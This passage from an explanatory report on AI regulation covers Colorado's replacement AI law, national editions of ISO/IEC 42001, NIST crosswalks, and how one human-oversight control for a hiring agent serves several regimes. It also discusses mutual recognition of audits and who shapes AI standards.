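Colorado's original law never took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May 2026. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that losing the defences matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. That is plausible, because an employer can check whether it sent a notice much more easily than whether it took reasonable care.

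From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires an employer in the state to tell applicants when it uses a system that materially influences hiring. If an applicant is unsuccessful, the employer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language, and the applicant can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The employer must keep records showing its compliance for at least three years. The law covers only technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals, so it does not cover the operations agent.

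A company that prepared for ISO/IEC 42001 certification partly to qualify for the Colorado defence lost that defence before it could use it. Its logs and list of AI systems will still help with the new duties, but a legislature can remove the legal benefit of following a voluntary standard. Federal policy adds to the uncertainty. Shook, Hardy & Bacon warn that the US Justice Department may sue to stop Colorado's new law. When the Texas governor signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he noted that federal law might eventually prohibit states from enforcing their own AI rules.

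### The same text in many countries

ISO/IEC 42001 has spread much further as a national standard than as a legal defence. Standards Australia (2024) adopted it in February 2024, two months after ISO published it. Singapore's edition, Singapore Standards eShop's *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024), and the US edition are both identical to ISO's. China issued its version, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), in November 2024 with only small editorial changes, such as a shorter title. Japan followed in August 2025 with the Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42001* (2025).

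Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK, Switzerland and Türkiye, had to adopt the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

A shared standard is an achievement, since few AI rules are the same in China, the EU and the United States. A Chinese supplier and a German customer can discuss clause 6 of the standard and mean the same thing by it. A government can also cite its own national edition, which is often easier than citing a foreign document.

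Adoption does not make the standard compulsory. The Chinese edition is a "recommended" standard, and following the European one creates no presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. Standards Australia points out that certification arrangements are outside the standard's scope, so an auditor in one country may accept a risk assessment that an auditor in another would reject, even if both use the same text.

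### What a crosswalk can show

Where the texts differ, companies often use a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document to those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen for the AI RMF. NIST wrote some of them, including a January 2023 crosswalk to a draft of ISO/IEC 23894, ISO's guidance on AI risk. A US standards committee has since replaced that crosswalk and added one for ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on impact assessments. Microsoft supplied the crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001. The only entry for the EU AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

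NIST checks the crosswalks before listing them, but it doesn't endorse the other documents or promise that either document covers everything in the other. That caution is sensible because readers can easily infer more overlap from a row in a table than there is.

A crosswalk can match provisions that call for different work, as Microsoft's does on NIST's website. MEASURE 2.11 in the AI RMF calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The crosswalk matches this to ISO guidance on assessing a system's effects on individuals and society. The employer could write a thoughtful impact assessment about older applicants and mark that row complete without ever running the test that revealed a 20-point gap between the age groups. The crosswalk is also based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the published standard, and one row gives the wrong title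 for the guidance on AI roles. A company should check each match against the current text before relying on it.

The crosswalk with Japan's guidelines for businesses is more informative because it has a column for differences. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics and lists no differences for 33 of them, including human oversight. NIST says this means it found no major conceptual differences, though smaller ones may exist. The differences it does list can be useful. For example, when a company retires an AI system, NIST emphasises doing so safely, while Japan focuses on what the company should tell the people affected, so a company active in both countries would want to do both.

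Such close agreement is easier to reach when both documents are voluntary and written in general terms. For example, Japan and the US can both recommend human oversight without deciding whether a recruiter must read every rejected application.

Singapore's first crosswalk with NIST, from October 2023, maps the AI RMF to AI Verify, a framework for testing AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. The matches are rarely one to one. In NIST (2023), the first category of the Govern function corresponds to AI Verify items under nine headings, from transparency to human oversight. A second crosswalk, from NIST (2025), maps AI Verify to the Generative AI Profile. Neither crosswalk covers Singapore's framework for AI agents, which came out in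 2026.

### One control for the recruitment agent

Human oversight is a good test of how much work a company can reuse, because nearly all these documents require or recommend it. Suppose the employer adopts one control for all its offices. The agent may not send a rejection until a trained recruiter has read the application and made a provisional decision. She then sees the agent's ranking, makes her final decision and gives a reason. She can overrule the agent or stop it.

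For each application, the system records the model and prompt versions, the ranking, both of the recruiter's decisions, her reason and the times. The employer also keeps her training record and checks each month how often recruiters change their minds after seeing the ranking, to catch reviews that have become routine.

| Document | What the control and its records provide | What the employer or supplier still has to do |
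|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence for clause 7.2 on competence and for the controls on responsible use (A.9.3) and event logs (A.6.2.8) | Explain the control in the statement of applicability, audit it and review it |
| AI RMF | Results for GOVERN 3.2 on roles, MAP 3.5 on oversight and MEASURE 2.4 on monitoring | Nothing that an outsider checks |
| EU AI Act | Much of the employer's duty to assign competent overseers and keep logs | The supplier must meet Article 14 and complete its own conformity assessment |
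| Colorado's law from 2027 | Records of how a person took part in the decision | Notify applicants, explain adverse decisions and review them again on request |

One control and one set of records can therefore meet much of what all four require. The employer doesn't need a separate approval screen for each country, and an auditor in Munich and an investigator in Denver could examine the same log.

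The largest remaining difference is who has to act. Article 14 requires the agent's supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the agent's limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret and overrule its rankings, and stop it. If the agent cannot hold a rejection for review, the employer could build that step into its own mail system. The supplier would still have to meet Article 14, and the employer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not help the supplier do so.

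The documents also differ in how easily the employer could stop reviewing every rejection. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it could switch to a monthly sample if a manager accepted the extra risk. Under the AI RMF, it could switch without asking anyone. In the EU, it must follow the supplier's instructions for overseeing a high-risk system, and an authority can investigate if it doesn't.

Record retention periods also need to be set for each jurisdiction. The AI Act will require the employer to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, while Colorado requires compliance records to be kept for three years. The employer may not be able to keep everything for three years everywhere, because EU data protection law prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, and the employer might struggle to justify keeping a rejected German applicant's file that long because of a Colorado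 law. Following the strictest rule everywhere works when one jurisdiction simply requires more than another, but not when one law requires a company to keep data that another requires it to delete.

### Where Dhiman thinks unification stops

Dhiman proposes a more general version of this exercise. A company would keep one register of controls, grouped under eight headings such as human oversight and data quality. Each control would be linked to the clauses it serves in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act, and to the evidence for it. The company could set up the ISO management system first, use NIST's functions to assess risk, and treat the Act as the minimum wherever it applies.

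This should save work, but Dhiman has no figures for how much. The model is conceptual, and he leaves testing it on real systems to future research. The most important limit he identifies is legal. A company can reuse evidence, but a certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act. He calls treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences". An authority could ask an employer the same questions whether or not the agent it bought was certified.

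The same agent can also be rated differently under different documents. If new tests find almost no gap in how the recruitment agent ranks applicants of different ages, its measured risk may now be modest, but it will still be high-risk under the AI Act because it ranks job applicants. Conversely, the operations agent is in the Act's lowest tier, although the company considers its access to customer records a serious danger in its own assessment.

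Dhiman recommends recording every verdict separately instead of averaging them, mainly because a company might use a reassuring test result to ignore a legal duty. For agents, the opposite mistake may be just as dangerous. A busy compliance team could see the operations agent labeled "minimal risk" and stop reviewing it.

Enforcement also differs. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. One that neglects ISO/IEC 42001 may lose a certificate, and one that neglects the AI RMF faces no direct penalty. Dhiman adds that enforcement may vary between EU countries and that much of the Act relies on companies to assess themselves. If a company funds controls according to the possible fines, a unified register won't stop it from neglecting the operations agent.

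Finally, all three texts deal only partly with agents. A register combining them would have many entries on policies, data and documentation, but few on which commands an agent may run or when its credentials should expire. The register would at least make this gap visible, and the company could fill it from Singapore's framework, AIUC-1 or NIST's catalogue of security controls. Dhiman suggests adding new guidance on agents to the same structure in this way.

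Jurisdictions have made more progress on shared definitions, a more modest kind of unification. Dhiman notes that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI both align with the definition of an AI system used by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The Texas act's definition is very similar. If a company's agents count as AI systems under all of these texts, the company can at least start from one inventory.

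### Recognising audits from other countries

A company could save more if countries accepted each other's audits. To some extent they already do for management systems. National accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent, so a customer in Germany can rely on a certificate from an accredited auditor in India. These arrangements mainly help with voluntary certificates, and governments need separate agreements to accept foreign assessments under their laws.

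Suppliers could save a lot if countries accepted one another's audits. Suppose a supplier of agents sells in five countries, and each requires an eight-day audit of roughly the same things. The supplier pays for 40 auditor days. If the other four countries accepted the first audit and each added half a day on local law, the total would be 10. Small suppliers would gain the most, because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over. Experienced AI auditors are also scarce, and they could spend the 30 days saved on companies that nobody has audited yet.

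The main argument against recognition is that a mistake in one country would spread to the others. If five audits each independently have a 30% chance of missing a weakness, the chance that all five miss it is only about 0.2%, compared with 30% for one recognised audit. As with the accord's layers of checks, the real difference would be smaller if the auditors relied on the same documents. A company could also choose the most lenient country for its only audit. Checks between accreditation bodies reduce this risk, though a body may be reluctant to criticise a partner whose approval it also needs.

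Governments have tried to unify compliance for other products, with mixed results. The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998. It has worked for telecoms equipment, but the part on medical devices never came into full operation. Countries seem to accept foreign test results more easily when they agree on what to measure, and they agree on that far more for radio interference than for fairness in hiring.

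Under such agreements, the EU AI Act allows approved bodies from partner countries to do the work of notified bodies. This could help the makers of medical or biometric agents, but not the recruitment agent's supplier, which will assess its own conformity and so will have no outside audit for another country to recognise.

Sharing the evidence and letting each country decide for itself may be more realistic. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that the recruitment agent shortlists qualified older applicants eight percentage points less often than qualified younger ones. A country with a ten-point limit could approve the agent and one with a five-point limit could reject it, without either repeating the test. For this to work, the laboratory would have to report how it chose the applications. As with a certificate for an agent, the result would apply only to the version the laboratory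 tested.

### Whose interests the standards reflect

All of this assumes that the standards are worth sharing. Critics object that large companies and rich countries dominate standards bodies. Each country has one member in ISO, so Kenya formally has the same vote as Germany, but somebody has to pay for the experts' time during years of drafting. A large technology company can afford to send people to every meeting, while a trade union or a standards body in a poor country often cannot.

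Sixteen of the 21 organisations that drafted the Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001 are companies, including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant and a certification business. The drafters had little chance to change the standard's substance, because the text is almost identical to ISO's, but they are still likely to strongly influence how Chinese companies interpret it.

Governments also compete through standards. According to Science and Technology Daily's *National Industrial Standards for AI* (2025), China aimed to take part in developing more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. NIST likewise aims to secure American leadership through its work on agents. If a country gets its companies' methods into an international standard, those companies avoid the cost of adapting, which may fall on everyone else instead.

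Defenders of companies' role in writing standards usually argue that companies know how the technology works and that the rules keep the process open. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026) lists national bodies and other international organisations, both governmental and non-governmental, among those involved in developing the standard. Outside organisations can comment on drafts but do not vote. ISO's consensus rule also helps, but only if somebody is there to object, and older job applicants, for example, have no delegation.

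The objection is more serious for some subjects than for others. The recruitment agent's applicants lose nothing if engineers from large companies decide how a log should record the time of an action, but they could lose a great deal if those engineers decided how large a gap between age groups is acceptable. The WTO rule could also put pressure on countries that had no part in that decision to follow it. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem by setting no such limit, but each company then chooses its own, and the applicants usually have no say in that either.
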